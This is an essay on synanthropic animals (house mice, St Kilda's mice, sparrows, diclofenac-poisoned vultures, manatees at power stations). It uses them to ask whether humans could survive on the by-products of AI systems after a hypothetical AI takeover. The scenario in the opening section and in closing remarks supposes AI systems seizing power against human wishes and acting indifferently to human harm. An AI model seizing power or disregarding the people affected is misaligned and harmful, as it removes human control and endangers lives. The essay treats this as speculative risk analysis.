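# Synanthropic species: animals that live off human settlements, and whether humans could live that way beside AI

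## What a synanthropic species is, and why the question is put to humans

A synanthrope is a wild species, or one population of a species, that benefits from living among people, although they neither keep nor breed it. Examples include brown rats, house sparrows, German cockroaches and the house mouse, which has the oldest well-dated history of them all. These animals eat stored grain, crops and rubbish, and they shelter in walls, barns and sewers. People intended none of this for them and have worked hard to keep some of them out, but many flourish anyway.

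If AI systems came to hold decisive power over the world against human wishes (an AI takeover) and then built for ends of their own, some people might survive by using structures and by-products that were never meant for them. The AI systems would be the host, meaning the party whose buildings, stores and waste the other party uses, and humans would be in roughly the position that mice are in now. The idea has some appeal because it needs no goodwill from the host. The AI systems would only have to leave enough for people to live on and not bother to clear them out. How likely that is depends partly on how such arrangements go for animals, which there is plenty of evidence about.

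### Commensal, anthrodependent, domestic

Biologists have several overlapping words for animals that live with people, and they use them inconsistently. The most common is "commensal", from the Latin for sharing a table. In the textbook sense, one party to a commensal relation gains and the other is unaffected, which ecologists write as +/0. Very few animals in human settlements fit that definition. Rats, for example, eat crops and carry disease. In *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues (2016) give feral cats as a harder case. The cats carry toxoplasmosis, which infects people, but they also eat rodents that carry many more diseases, so it is unclear whether their net effect on people is good or bad. It is safer to use "commensal" loosely, for a party that gains from another while affecting it little,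 and to remember that animals living with people often harm them.

Hulme-Beaman and colleagues also coined the word that matters most for the human question. A population is anthrodependent if it relies on what people provide, so that it would collapse or vanish if people withdrew it. Synanthrope is the wider term. Some synanthropes are anthrodependent, and others merely do better near people than they would elsewhere. (Some authors keep "synanthropic" for the second group only, which causes a fair amount of confusion in the literature.)

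Domesticated animals also depend on people, often completely, so dependence alone does not separate a dairy cow from a rat. The difference is that people protect domestic animals from hunger, predators and weather, help them breed, and in the later stages of domestication choose which ones breed. People don't do this for synanthropes. Feral dogs are a borderline case. In the populations that Hulme-Beaman and colleagues describe, pregnant females and pups get no preferential access to food, and numbers hold up only because new strays keep arriving from human households. Humans whom AI systems fed, protected and managed would be in the position of domestic animals, whereas synanthropic humans would live off what the AI systems left behind.

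### Avoiders, adapters and exploiters

Urban ecologists also group species by their abundance at different distances from the city centre. Urban avoiders disappear from cities, urban adapters persist in them, and urban exploiters reach their highest numbers there. *The ecology of sprawl* traces this grouping to two papers. For one of them, *Land use and avian species diversity along an urban gradient*, Blair (1996) counted summer resident birds at six sites in Santa Clara County, California: a biological preserve, a recreational area, a golf course, a residential neighbourhood, an office park and a business district. Native species predominated in the preserve but gave way to invasive and exotic ones at the more developed sites. In southwestern Ohio, European starlings are most abundant at the urban end of such a gradient, and ovenbirds, small woodland warblers, are most abundant at the natural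 end.

The Urban Wildlife Project, a University of Wisconsin site that lists the house mouse as an exploiter, rightly calls the scheme simplified, since it records abundance but not whether a population could manage without the city. All six sites in the Californian survey were once oak woodland, so comparing them also gives some idea of what happens to the animals that were there first. On the whole, they gave way to newcomers. People would be the earlier residents in a world rebuilt by AI systems, so the starling's success is weaker evidence that they would do well there than it seems.

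### Dependence on an unstable supply

Under older definitions, a species was commensal if it lived in houses. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues think this picks out the wrong animals. Kestrels roost on buildings without depending on them, while some farmland brown rats live well away from any rubbish tip but travel 3–6 km in a night to feed at one. They propose classifying populations by dependence instead, using three scales: how far a population's home range overlaps with human environments, how much it takes from them, and how well it can compete in the natural habitat nearby. Black rats in northern Europe could not fall back on that habitat, since they survive there only because they can live in houses.

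Their other main claim is that what these animals depend on is unstable, contrary to the common assumption that towns and farms smooth out the seasons. Storing food and shipping it around does that for people, but it can make things worse for an animal with a small home range.

Farms provide plenty of food for animals, but the supply swings between glut and near absence. Pests take 5–15% of cereals on average before and after harvest. Harvest strips a field within days and moves the crop into storage, where trade or conflict can empty the store without warning. A glut can also be dangerous, because the few mice living in an empty barn must suddenly compete with many others when the grain comes in.

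Natural habitats have less food, but its timing is easier to predict, and catastrophes are rare. Oaks and beeches produce heavy crops of seed in some years, called mast years, and light crops in others. Seed is scarce by January after a light crop, but after a heavy one it lasts until the following summer, and some rodents then breed all year.

Towns have the most food of the three and supply it at a fairly constant rate through the year. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues put the food litter that people drop in the streets of New York at about 2.6 kg per person per year, and household food waste at 50 kg or more. The household figure comes from a general review of food waste, not from New York, so the two should not be added to get a total for the city. The street litter comes to about seven grams per person per day, roughly a twentieth of what households throw out. Nobody knows what share of the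 household waste animals eat.

Rats have competitors for food on the street as well. *Study Finds Insects Play Important Role in Dealing with Garbage* (NC State, 2014) describes the Manhattan research behind the litter figure. The researchers put measured portions of potato chips, cookies and hot dogs in street medians and parks, with one set in a cage that only insects and other arthropods could enter and another in the open. After 24 hours, more food was gone from the open set, which means that larger animals such as rats and pigeons were eating from the same supply. The team estimated that arthropods alone could remove 4–6.5 kg of food a year from a single median. A waste stream therefore supports fewer rats than it would if they ate all of it.

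Even so, the town is risky because a rich food supply on one block can disappear very quickly. A demolition, a redevelopment or a change in waste collection can remove it, even while the city as a whole throws away as much as before.

The examples supporting the instability claim are convincing at the scale of a barn or a city block. But the year-round comparison of town, farm and wild habitat is a sketch of general tendencies, not a set of measurements, and Hulme-Beaman and colleagues themselves list it among the open questions. They also think urban and agricultural supplies have been getting steadier over recent centuries, and that more uniform human environments might in time allow specialists to appear.

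They argue that, for now, animals that breed fast, tolerate crowding and eat almost anything have the advantage, because they can rebuild from a few survivors after each local collapse. Humans have a broad diet and cope well with crowding, but they breed slowly. A human population that lost most of its members would need generations to recover, while mice need a few good seasons.

### A stricter test, and three animals that try it

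Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, define a population as human-commensal only if it depends on human resources and differs genetically from the wild ancestral population. They predict that a dependent population would die out or decline significantly in numbers or range if those resources were removed. The dependence must last over generations, and the environment must be one that people consistently use or maintain. The human body does not count as a resource.

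Researchers can sometimes test the prediction directly. In the experiment that *Waste reduction decreases rat activity from peri-urban environment* describes, the activity of invasive rats on the edge of town fell once the refuse was gone, while the activity of native rodents in the same area hardly changed. (Activity is not quite the same thing as numbers, but the contrast between the two groups is what the test predicts.)

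Fawthrop and colleagues apply their definition to populations, because one species can live differently in different places. Tree sparrows live close to people in East Asia but have little to do with them in western Europe. A population's way of life can also change. Some city blackbirds have partly stopped migrating, and Fawthrop and colleagues name them as candidates for becoming commensal later.

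The American black bear clearly fails the first condition. It scavenges food waste in towns, sometimes persistently, but it does so opportunistically and does not need this food to survive.

The barn swallow takes almost nothing from people except a place to nest, and it probably does not use human food at all. In many populations the birds have moved from caves and cliffs to human-made structures, according to *Mitogenomes Reveal Novel Phylogeographic Patterns and Temporal Evolutionary History of Barn Swallows* (2026). Fawthrop and colleagues treat the species as a commensal that specialises in a single resource, so shelter can be enough to create dependence. The genetic condition is harder to check. *The Mitogenome Relationships and Phylogeography of Barn Swallows (Hirundo rustica)*, which compares 411 complete mitochondrial genomes, finds lineages particular to almost every subspecies.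 But it dates the species' spread out of Africa, or somewhere near it, to about 280,000 years ago and its arrival in the Americas to at least 51,000 years ago. Genetic differences that old cannot be a response to buildings, so other evidence is needed to show that a population has adapted to buildings.

The common weasel no longer lives in Israel, but it once did. *Weasels (Mustela nivalis) from the Hellenistic well at Shaar-Ha'amaqim* (Bar-Oz, Segal and Dayan, 2000) reports three skulls and an arm bone from an underground cistern dated to 250–150 BCE, and older finds reach back to about 9,000 BCE. The nearest relatives of those animals seem to be an isolated population in Egypt. Fawthrop and colleagues suggest that the ancient weasels may have been human-commensal and that they died out locally even though people went on living there. Their paper is not quite consistent, since elsewhere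 it uses the same weasels as an example of a population that lives on after losing its commensal status. Bones in a cistern also cannot establish that the animals depended on people. If the suggestion is right, though, the case is uncomfortable for the human comparison, because the host stayed, prospered and changed how it used the land, while the dependent animal disappeared, possibly without anyone wanting it to.

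Of the two requirements in this stricter definition, dependence and genetic distinctness, only dependence carries over to humans. People living on what AI systems leave behind would be dependent from the start, long before any genetic change could accumulate. Fawthrop and colleagues allow for populations that are dependent but not genetically distinct, and expect that there may be more of them as human activity spreads.

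### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every animal discussed below.

1. What does it live on?
2. What happens when that supply stops?
3. What happens when people try to remove it?
4. Why do people tolerate it where it is?

The first two questions are the dependence test in plain words. For the third, the people's aim matters a great deal. Control holds numbers down, while eradication removes every individual from a defined area, and an animal that easily survives control may not survive eradication. The fourth question is there because food and shelter do not explain everything. Barn swallows nest beside doors, within reach of anyone who wants to knock the nest down. *The relationship between nest location selection of Barn swallows (Hirundo rustica)* connects the birds' safety there with local custom: the old belief that led people to worship swallows has faded,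 but elderly residents still think people should protect them. An AI host might have no equivalent custom.

The animals were chosen because their outcomes differed, and they are not a random sample of the species that have ended up living near people. We therefore can't estimate the odds of success by counting how many of them succeeded. Nearly all of them also gained a foothold at some point, which many urban avoiders never did.

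## The house mouse: a habitat opened by settlement and closed by departure

House mice began living among people about 3,000 years before farming. *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) dates this to about 15,000 years ago in the Levant, an area that includes parts of present-day Israel, Lebanon and Syria. The Natufians, who lived there, hunted and gathered, but some of them had begun to stay in one place for long periods. Weissbrod thinks the mice came for small stores of wild grain, which people needed once they stopped moving constantly, as he explains in Bittel's *Humans 'Domesticated' Mice 15,000 Years Ago* (2017). Houses also gave the mice some protection from predators, according to the South China Morning Post's *Where there's a house, there's a mouse*.

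### Counting teeth at Ain Mallaha

The evidence for this comes mostly from teeth. Two similar mice lived in the region, the house mouse and the short-tailed mouse (*Mus macedonicus*), which tolerates people less well. Their molars have slightly different outlines, so the team could assign fossil teeth to one species or the other by measuring the outlines in high-resolution images, a technique called geometric morphometrics (Washington University in St. Louis, *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement*). The teeth came from deposits reaching back 200,000 years, which let the team compare the settled period with the long period before it.

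At Ain Mallaha, a Natufian site in the Jordan Valley, Weissbrod and colleagues found that house mice displaced wild short-tailed mice while people occupied the site heavily, and lost ground to them when people moved around more. The climate had turned cold and dry, and the Natufians went back to staying only as long as the food nearby lasted. Their more frequent absence was enough to reduce the house mice's share without anyone driving them out. It is less clear how far that share fell. Bittel reports that the short-tailed mouse became dominant again, while Washington University in St. Louis describes the two species as reaching a balance. By the onset of farming, house mice made up 80% of the mice, according to Archaeology's *Mice May Have Lived With Humans Long Before Farming*.

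To interpret these proportions, the team wanted a present-day case where they could observe how much people moved. They set traps in and around the settlements of Maasai herders in southern Kenya, who move their cattle with the seasons and live alongside two closely related species of spiny mouse. The two species were about equally common in the area as a whole, but inside the houses 87% of the animals caught were *Acomys ignitus* and 13% were *Acomys wilsoni*. Bittel compares this with the split of 80% house mice to 20% short-tailed mice at Ain Mallaha, in layers between 12,000 and 13,000 years old. Weissbrod calls the match the key to the rest of the sequence.

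The match is suggestive, but it is a single comparison between different animals on different continents. It suggests that a half-settled way of life could plausibly produce such a split, but doesn't establish that it did so in the Jordan Valley. The argument also risks being circular. The researchers propose using the proportions of mice to infer how settled ancient people were, but they can't do that at a site whose mice they also use as proof that settlement favours house mice. The argument therefore needs evidence for Natufian movements that doesn't come from the mice, such as the climate record.

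### Commensal, parasite or half-domesticated

In a letter to the journal, *Mammal domestication and the symbiotic spectrum*, Dekel, Machluf and colleagues (2017) objected to what they read as a claim that the mice had gone through a process of domestication. In their view, the mice were parasites drawn by refuse to both nomadic and settled camps, whereas early dealings with wolves and wild boar brought hunter-gatherers some benefit.

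In their reply, *Preagricultural commensal niches for the house mouse and origins of human sedentism* (2017), Weissbrod and colleagues said they had argued for neither domestication nor mutualism, a relation in which both parties gain. They also rejected the word "parasite", arguing that mice don't need human hosts to exist and that the harm they do, by eating food and spreading disease, is not strictly direct.

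They are right about domestication, since nobody kept or bred these mice. Dekel and colleagues' reading is somewhat understandable, because the university's own announcement called commensalism "an early phase of domestication". The disagreement about refuse matters more. Hunter-gatherers leave refuse whether they stay for a week or a decade, so refuse alone does not explain why house mice became less common when people began to move again. Weissbrod and colleagues instead credit the whole setting that a long stay creates, including the buildings and the changes in predation and relations between species. The sequence at Ain Mallaha fits this explanation better.

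The other half of their reply, that mice do not depend on people, is harder to accept as it stands. Agwamba, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic structure and demographic history of house mice in western Europe*, note that some authors consider the house mouse anthrodependent. The two claims cannot both be true of the whole species, but each can be true of some populations, and islands have examples of both.

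### Grain, towns and ships

Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, traced the later spread of the house mouse using 829 specimens from 43 archaeological contexts, dated to between 40,000 and 3,000 years ago. They compared the shape of the first lower molar with that of 512 genetically identified mice. Only 85 specimens were suitable for DNA and radiocarbon tests, and these yielded 15 usable sequences and 17 dates, so most of the identifications rest on tooth shape.

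The oldest house mice in the collection had no connection to people and come from caves in the Zagros mountains of Iran, where birds of prey probably left them. In the southern Levant, the species is missing from many older cave deposits and first appears at Ain Mallaha, about 14,500 years ago. Cucchi and colleagues think it spread naturally to the Levant only after the coldest part of the last ice age. If so, settlement may have helped the house mouse get established in a region that was new to it, where another mouse species already occupied the open country.

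House mice were living in farming villages in the Levant by 12,000 years ago and had crossed to Cyprus by about 10,800 years ago, presumably as stowaways. The evidence for that first crossing is thin, consisting of one identified molar from the floor of a communal building at the village of Klimonas, 41 mouse remains of undetermined species, and gnaw marks on pig bones. Some of the 41 could belong to Cyprus's native mouse. Later villages on the island contain many house mice, so the species certainly made the crossing, though the estimated date may change.

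People had also brought cats to Cyprus by about 9,500 years ago, probably to control the mice. House mice were still living there 8,000 years ago, so the cats at most limited their numbers. People seem to have tolerated the mice only because they could not keep them out.

The spread then stalled. Farmers carried their way of life into northern Greece between 9,000 and 8,000 years ago, but all ten samples from Neolithic sites on the Greek mainland came from the wild short-tailed mouse. House mice of the Near Eastern subspecies appear in the Aegean only in Bronze Age towns on Crete and Santorini, about 4,000 years ago. A mouse jawbone from the cargo of the Uluburun ship, which sank off southern Turkey in the Late Bronze Age, suggests that they travelled by ship. A second subspecies had reached Romania and Serbia by about 6,500 years ago. Cucchi and colleagues link both arrivals to larger settlements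 and networks of exchange.

Ten samples are weak evidence of an absence, but genetic data support the same conclusion. Agwamba and colleagues compared 83 whole genomes and estimated that the mouse populations of western Europe separated from one another between 1,500 and 5,500 years ago, well after farming arrived. The estimate assumes one generation a year, so the dates would be more recent if mice bred all year round indoors. The genetic groups also match human ones fairly closely, and mice from Portugal and south-western Spain fall on separate branches although they live next to each other. This pattern would be expected if mice spread mainly by human transport.

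Stored grain alone was not enough for house mice to move in. They joined Greek farmers only after thousands of years of grain growing, apparently because settlements had been too small and had too little traffic between them. People living on what AI systems leave behind might face the same difficulty, since a supply can exist for a long time in a form or place they cannot use.

### St Kilda after the people left

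The best-known case of the reverse process comes from St Kilda, a group of islands 41 miles west of North Uist in the Outer Hebrides. Two kinds of mouse lived there. The field mouse, the same species as the wood mouse of the British mainland, probably arrived with people, perhaps more than a thousand years ago. The house mouse, also introduced, had evolved into a local form larger than the ordinary one, according to the University of St Andrews' museum record of a specimen.

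By 1930 only 36 islanders were left, and they asked the government to evacuate them. A report in *The Times*, reproduced by the National Library of Scotland, describes a steamer loading their cattle and the last of their sheep before a naval sloop came for the people at the end of August. The house mice then died out, but the field mice still live there.

Accounts differ on how long the house mouse took to die out after the 1930 evacuation. The University of St Andrews says it survived for eight years. Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice*, a page based largely on the research of the zoologist R. J. Berry, says it declined rapidly to extinction. *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods* (Bicknell, Walker and colleagues, 2020) says it disappeared soon after the evacuation, which the paper misdates to 1931. Harrisson and Moy-Thomas published a paper on the island's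 mice in 1933, soon enough after the evacuation to bear on the early decline but too early to settle whether any mice survived until 1938.

Some St Kildans came back to spend the summer in the houses until war broke out in 1939, according to the National Trust for Scotland's *St Kilda the evacuation of a community*. Their visits may have kept a few mice alive longer than if everyone had stayed away, though they would have helped little in winter.

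The cause of the extinction is also disputed. The University of St Andrews attributes it to the mouse's reliance on human habitation for food. Berry and Tricker (1969) blamed competition with the field mouse for resources, according to Tattersall, Smith and Nowell's *Experimental colonisation of contrasting habitats by house mice* (1997). Fair Isle Bird Observatory says field mice may have invaded the places where house mice lived and somehow kept them from breeding, but that the reasons "are not precisely known". Berry and Tricker wrote almost forty years after the evacuation, and their study was mainly of the mice of Foula, in Shetland, with notes on two other islands. They could compare St Kilda with places where both species still lived, but by then no one could observe the two species competing on St Kilda itself.

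*Variation in body and tooth size with island area in small mammals* (Lister and Hall, 2014) gives the lifespan of a free-living house mouse as about 14–18 months. If field mice had stopped the house mice from breeding altogether, the last house mice should have died within about two years. Survival for eight years would mean that several generations were born after the people left, so competition or hunger must have reduced their numbers more gradually.

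The hunger and competition explanations overlap, because the island did have food. Bicknell and colleagues trapped 591 field mice on St Kilda between 2010 and 2012 and used chemical traces in their blood to work out what they ate. Near the main seabird colony, seabirds made up a large part of the diet, particularly in the breeding season, though the method cannot distinguish killing from scavenging. Elsewhere on the island, mice can eat insects and other invertebrates, plants and dead sheep. No one knows whether house mice could have lived on the same food in the 1930s. But a small rodent could clearly feed itself on St Kilda without people, and the field mice, which were better placed to do so, already did. The likeliest explanation is that the house mice went hungry partly because the field mice were there.

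### Fed, sheltered and still extinct

An experiment in southern England supports that reading. Tattersall and colleagues released 18 groups of house mice, each with three males and nine females, into stacks of straw bales. Nine stacks stood in derelict buildings and nine in woodland. Every group had shelter and a box of wheat, so lack of food could not easily explain a failure.

After ten days, 83% of the original mice were still present in the woods, compared with 39% in the buildings. After 64 days, 6% remained in the woods and 32% in the buildings. All the woodland groups were gone within three months, while those in buildings generally settled and bred.

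Competition and predation probably worked together. Wood mice lived all around the woodland stacks, and the house mice rarely left them, which made them easy prey. Only 7% of house mouse captures there were away from the stack, compared with 34% at the buildings. The researchers found weasel nests and droppings in four of the eight woodland stacks they took apart, but no sign of predators in eight stacks from the buildings. Tattersall and colleagues note that their design could not separate the two causes because they removed neither the wood mice nor the weasels.

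St Kilda had no weasels, and once the house mouse had gone, the field mouse was the only land predator left on the islands. The English experiment therefore only partly matches what happened there. It does show that food and shelter may not save house mice where other animals already live.

### House mice without people

Where there are no such rivals, house mice often manage well without people. They live wild in the woodlands of New Zealand, which have no other small rodents, although at densities of only 0.6–3.3 per hectare. They also live on Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where sealers probably landed them. *The Mice of St. Kilda* (1899) mentions that house mice had arrived by accident on the Salvage Islands, north of the Canaries, and become a wild race. Tattersall and colleagues conclude from a number of such studies that permanent populations are most common where niches are empty,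 either because an island has few species or because farming, mining or fire has disturbed the land. In Australia, experiments in which researchers removed one species and watched the other showed that house mice compete less well than a native mouse, except at very high densities.

People can tip this balance by being present. On Fair Isle, between Orkney and Shetland, both species survive alongside a human population. Lister and Hall give figures for 24 inhabited Scottish and Faroese islands with house mice. They list field mice on ten of them, each of which had at least 64 people in 1961, the population of Fair Isle. The three islands with fewer than ten people had no rodents other than house mice. The competition account predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because small islands tend to have both fewer people and fewer species. Since all 24 islands were inhabited, none shows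 what happens to house mice after people leave, as St Kilda does. Lister and Hall also found no sign that competitors affected the size of house mice after allowing for island area.

Whether a population of house mice can live without people therefore depends partly on which other animals live nearby. Having wild ancestors does not guarantee that it can, since the mice of St Kilda had them too. Humans can at present live without AI systems, and might return to farming or foraging if the by-products they lived on ran out, provided they still had land to do it on. The mice of St Kilda had an advantage in this respect, because the people left the land behind and took only the livestock. AI systems that stopped producing something useful to people would probably still be there, using the land for something else, and so would compete with the people who had lived off them.

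## Sparrows, vultures and manatees: living on by-products that the host can change

The people of St Kilda cut off the house mouse's supply by leaving. A host can also do this without leaving, by changing how it travels, farms or makes electricity. House sparrows came to rely on spilled grain, South Asian vultures on dead cattle and Florida manatees on warm waste water, all by-products of human activity. Nobody set out to harm these animals, but city sparrows seem to have lost much of their grain when people stopped using horses, and the vultures' food became poisonous, though there was as much of it as ever. The manatees still have their warm water, partly because regulators require power companies to maintain it.

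### The house sparrow after the horse

The house sparrow probably began living with people when farming arose in the Middle East some 10,000 years ago, and then spread across Eurasia with the crops, according to *Beak and skull shapes of human commensal and non-commensal house sparrows*. One Central Asian subspecies, *Passer domesticus bactrianus*, apparently kept the older way of life. It migrates, lives in grassland and wetland away from settlements, and eats the seeds of wild grasses. Researchers can therefore compare it with the sparrows that live off people.

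The skull study does this with 101 birds of five subspecies from Iran. Farming made cereal grains larger and changed their structure, so the researchers expected the birds that ate them to have different beaks and skulls. The subspecies that live with people share subtle but consistent features that *bactrianus* lacks. This fits adaptation to a grain diet, but the two groups also differ in other ways, such as migration, that could have affected their skeletons.

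Fawthrop and colleagues use the house sparrow to illustrate the simplest route to meeting their stricter definition, in which a population becomes more dependent and more genetically distinct at the same time. As with the barn swallow, though, genetic difference alone would be weak evidence of adaptation. *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* reports that sparrows introduced to North America went through bottlenecks, in which a few founders passed on only part of the original variation, and that early studies found them significantly different from European birds. These sparrows had moved from one set of human settlements to another, so chance could account for much of the difference. The skulls are more informative because they connect a physical change to a particular food.

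A sparrow in a city centre could not easily live as *bactrianus* does, because it has no wild grassland to return to and may no longer be well suited to living there.

The usual explanation for the fall in city sparrow numbers early in the twentieth century is that motor vehicles replaced horses. Sparrows ate the grain that horses spilled from their feed and left undigested in their dung, and much of this food disappeared from the streets with the horses. The explanation is plausible, but cities were changing in other ways too, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the fall was due to the loss of grain.

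The more recent decline is harder to explain because it has happened both in towns and on farmland. Fawthrop and colleagues suggest that some populations become so specialised in one kind of human environment that a local change in land use reduces their numbers, while others keep thriving in rural settlements. Sparrows fit the first part better than the second, because they have declined on farmland too.

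At least four rival explanations for the sparrows' decline lead to different predictions. Adult sparrows eat mostly seed but raise their chicks largely on insects, so if insects are scarce, chicks should starve while their parents stay well fed. If builders have sealed the gaps under roofs where sparrows nest, healthy adults should lack nest sites, and nest boxes should help. Cleaner farming, which leaves less spilled grain and weed seed, should hurt sparrows most in winter. Disease could kill birds even where food and nest sites are plentiful. Different causes could also affect different places, since sealed roofs are unlikely to explain a decline in open farmland, and tidier harvests can't explain much of one in the middle of a city.

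Whatever the mix of causes, thousands of years of living with people did not protect the sparrow when people changed how they live. Most of the changes blamed for its decline were improvements from the human point of view.

### How a cattle drug killed the vultures

Vultures in India seemed about as secure as an animal living off people can be. They eat only carrion, and India has more livestock than any other country, with over 500 million animals in the 2019 census. Hindus do not eat cows, and Muslims do not eat animals that were not slaughtered under halal rules, so farmers had many carcasses to dispose of and left them to the vultures, which can strip a cow in 40 minutes. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures (Frank and Sudarshan 2024, *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*).

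India's vulture population collapsed in the second half of the 1990s. In Keoladeo National Park, observers recorded 353 nesting pairs in 1984 and only half as many in 1996. People suspected a new disease, a build-up of pesticides, and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries.

Research in Pakistan identified the cause of the vultures' decline. In 2000 the Peregrine Fund, a conservation organisation, and the Ornithological Society of Pakistan set up study sites at 16 colonies of the white-backed vulture. Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues published the results in 2004 in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*. They dissected 259 dead adult and near-adult birds and found that 219 had uric acid deposits on their organs, usually a sign of kidney failure. Detailed tests on a smaller set of fresh carcasses ruled out the known causes of kidney failure, including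 heavy metals, pesticides and several viruses.

The birds fed mainly on dead livestock, so the team investigated veterinary drugs. They surveyed 74 vets and drug sellers, looking for a product that damages kidneys and can enter the body through food. Only diclofenac, a common painkiller, met both conditions. The team found it in the kidneys of all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 that had died of other causes.

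They then tested the explanation on captive birds. Both vultures given the dose recommended for mammals died within three days, as did one of two given a tenth of it. Another 20 ate meat from animals treated with the drug, and 13 of them died of kidney failure, including all ten that had taken in the most. Six birds that ate untreated meat stayed healthy. The numbers are small, but the captive birds developed the same kidney damage that the team had seen in wild ones, and the risk rose with the dose. *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) reports the same combination of drug residues and uric acid deposits in a high proportion of vultures found dead or dying in India and Nepal.

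Doctors had prescribed diclofenac since the 1970s, and it is harmless to cattle. Its price fell after a patent expired in the early 1990s and Indian companies brought out generic versions, so farmers began giving it to their livestock in about 1994. By 1996 the injectable form cost less than half what it had in 1991. Some of the treated animals died anyway, and farmers left their bodies out as they always had.

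### Why a few bad carcasses were enough

Most carcasses remained safe for vultures to eat. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* (Prakash, Bishwakarma and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that lethal doses in fewer than 0.8% of the available carcasses would have been enough to cause the vultures' decline.

Even a small share of lethal carcasses can kill many vultures, because each bird feeds from many carcasses. Suppose that a share *c* of carcasses is lethal and that a vulture feeds from *n* different carcasses a year. Its chance of avoiding poison all year is (1 − *c*)^*n*. If *c* is 0.5% and *n* is 120, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance is about 55%, so poisoning would kill nearly half the birds each year.

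Vultures can't make up such losses by breeding. Prakash and colleagues use a population model in which the birds first breed at five, 90–97% of adults normally survive each year, and a nest fails if either parent dies. Such a species depends on its adults surviving for many years, so a small extra risk of death at every meal does far more harm than an occasional bad season.

Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007), in *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, checked whether real carcasses were contaminated enough to explain the decline. They found measurable diclofenac in 10% of 1,848 liver samples taken from dead livestock in 2004 and 2005. (This doesn't conflict with the 0.8% estimate, which is the share of carcasses that would need to contain a lethal dose to explain the decline.) From these measurements and the feeding trials, they calculated that the white-backed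 vulture should be declining by 80–99% a year. Road counts had shown a fall of 48% a year between 2000 and 2003, but the calculation is imprecise and the two figures don't differ significantly. The result is good evidence that the drug was sufficient to cause the collapse, though it doesn't reliably show how fast the collapse happened.

By 2007 the white-backed vulture had fallen to 0.1% of its numbers in the early 1990s, and two related species together had fallen to 3.2%. If anything, these figures slightly understate the loss, because vultures were so common during the first survey that observers counted only groups of five or more. In later surveys they counted every bird.

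### The bans and a partial recovery

India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006, and Bangladesh in 2010, because of the harm to vultures. Prakash and colleagues analysed a further survey from 2011 and found that the decline had slowed and might have reversed for the white-backed vulture. The slowdown in India was about what they expected from the fall in diclofenac contamination, which is further evidence that the drug caused the decline.

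The ban was hard to enforce because people could still buy the same drug for human use. Some vets and farmers gave the human version to cattle until India banned the large multidose vials in 2015, according to the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. Other painkillers were also toxic to vultures. One of them, aceclofenac, quickly turns into diclofenac in the body. The British Ornithologists' Union reports that Nepal has followed India in banning aceclofenac and two other toxic drugs, ketoprofen and nimesulide.

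In Nepal, where vultures no longer die of diclofenac poisoning, the white-backed vulture population has grown by 13% a year since 2012, according to the University of Cambridge. About 95% of adults now survive each year, partly because so few birds are competing for food and nest sites. In India, numbers have been roughly stable since 2007, with no significant recovery. Down To Earth's *Vultures disappear from 72% of historical nesting sites, WII assessment reveals* reports that surveyors visited 425 historical nesting sites between 2023 and 2025 and confirmed nesting at only 120, although they also found 93 new sites.

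Even with the poison gone, a population at 0.1% of its former size would need about 57 years to recover fully if it grew at Nepal's rate, and longer if growth slowed as competition returned.

### What people lost with the vultures

The collapse of the vulture population also harmed people. Carcasses rotted in dumps or rivers, and feral dogs fed on the meat. Dogs spread rabies and clear a carcass much less thoroughly than vultures do. Farmers could have buried their dead animals deeply, but burial takes work, and the harm from dumping falls mostly on other people. As late as 2020, very few Indian cities had an incinerator or processing plant for carcasses.

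Frank and Sudarshan tried to measure the effect on human deaths. Nobody had counted vultures district by district before the collapse, so they used maps of the birds' ranges to separate districts that had suited vultures well from those that had not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends up to 1993. After that, the death rate in the districts that had suited vultures rose by 4.7% relative to the others. They calculate that this meant 104,386 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million.

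A substantial rise in deaths seems likely, but that number is much less certain. Official registration in India misses roughly half of all deaths, so a change in record-keeping that affected one group of districts more than the other could look like a change in mortality. Frank and Sudarshan try to guard against this by allowing for trends within each state or region. The evidence on dogs is thinner than the evidence on deaths, because the livestock census only began counting feral dogs systematically in 2012. However, the timing depended on an international patent and not on anything happening in the districts, which makes a coincidence less likely. The comparison districts had lost some vultures too, so the method may understate the effect.

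The vultures are the most worrying of these cases for anyone who hopes people could live safely on an AI system's by-products. They were useful to the host, their food never ran short, and few people wanted them gone. None of this protected them until researchers identified the cause, about ten years after farmers began using the drug. A new coolant or a cheaper building material could poison people living off the waste of AI systems just as accidentally. To prevent this, the AI systems would have to check how their changes affected people and care enough to act on what they found, and indifferent systems would have no reason to do either.

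### Manatees and warm waste water

Florida manatees are large plant-eating mammals that live at the northern edge of their species' range. They have no thick blubber and can die if they spend long in water below about 20°C. On cold days they gather at natural springs, in deep basins that hold the sun's warmth, or at power stations. Many of these stations cool their steam with water from a river or bay, then release the water warmer. Tampa Electric's Big Bend station uses about 600 million gallons a day this way, according to WLRN's *Power plants keep Florida manatees warm. What happens when they close?* (2024).

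*Winter Habitat Preferences for Florida Manatees and Vulnerability to Cold* (Laist, Taylor and Reynolds, 2013) reports that 48.5% of the manatees in the combined statewide winter counts from 1999 to 2011 were at power stations. In January 2010, during southern Florida's coldest 12 days since 1940, the share was 63.2%. Surveyors make these counts during cold spells, when manatees crowd into refuges, so the figures are a poor guide to where they are on mild days.

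More recent sources give similar or higher shares. In *Why manatees often lurk close to Florida's power plants* (Palomba, 2024), a state official says that over 60% use power stations in the cold season, and Fridrich's *A Warm-Water Action Plan for Manatees* gives 66%. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Manatees and Warm-Water Refuges* says two-thirds rely on them on the coldest days, but it cites Laist and colleagues, so this is probably the 63.2% rounded up. Overall, the counts suggest that about half of manatees use power stations in an ordinary cold spell and somewhat under two-thirds in a severe one.

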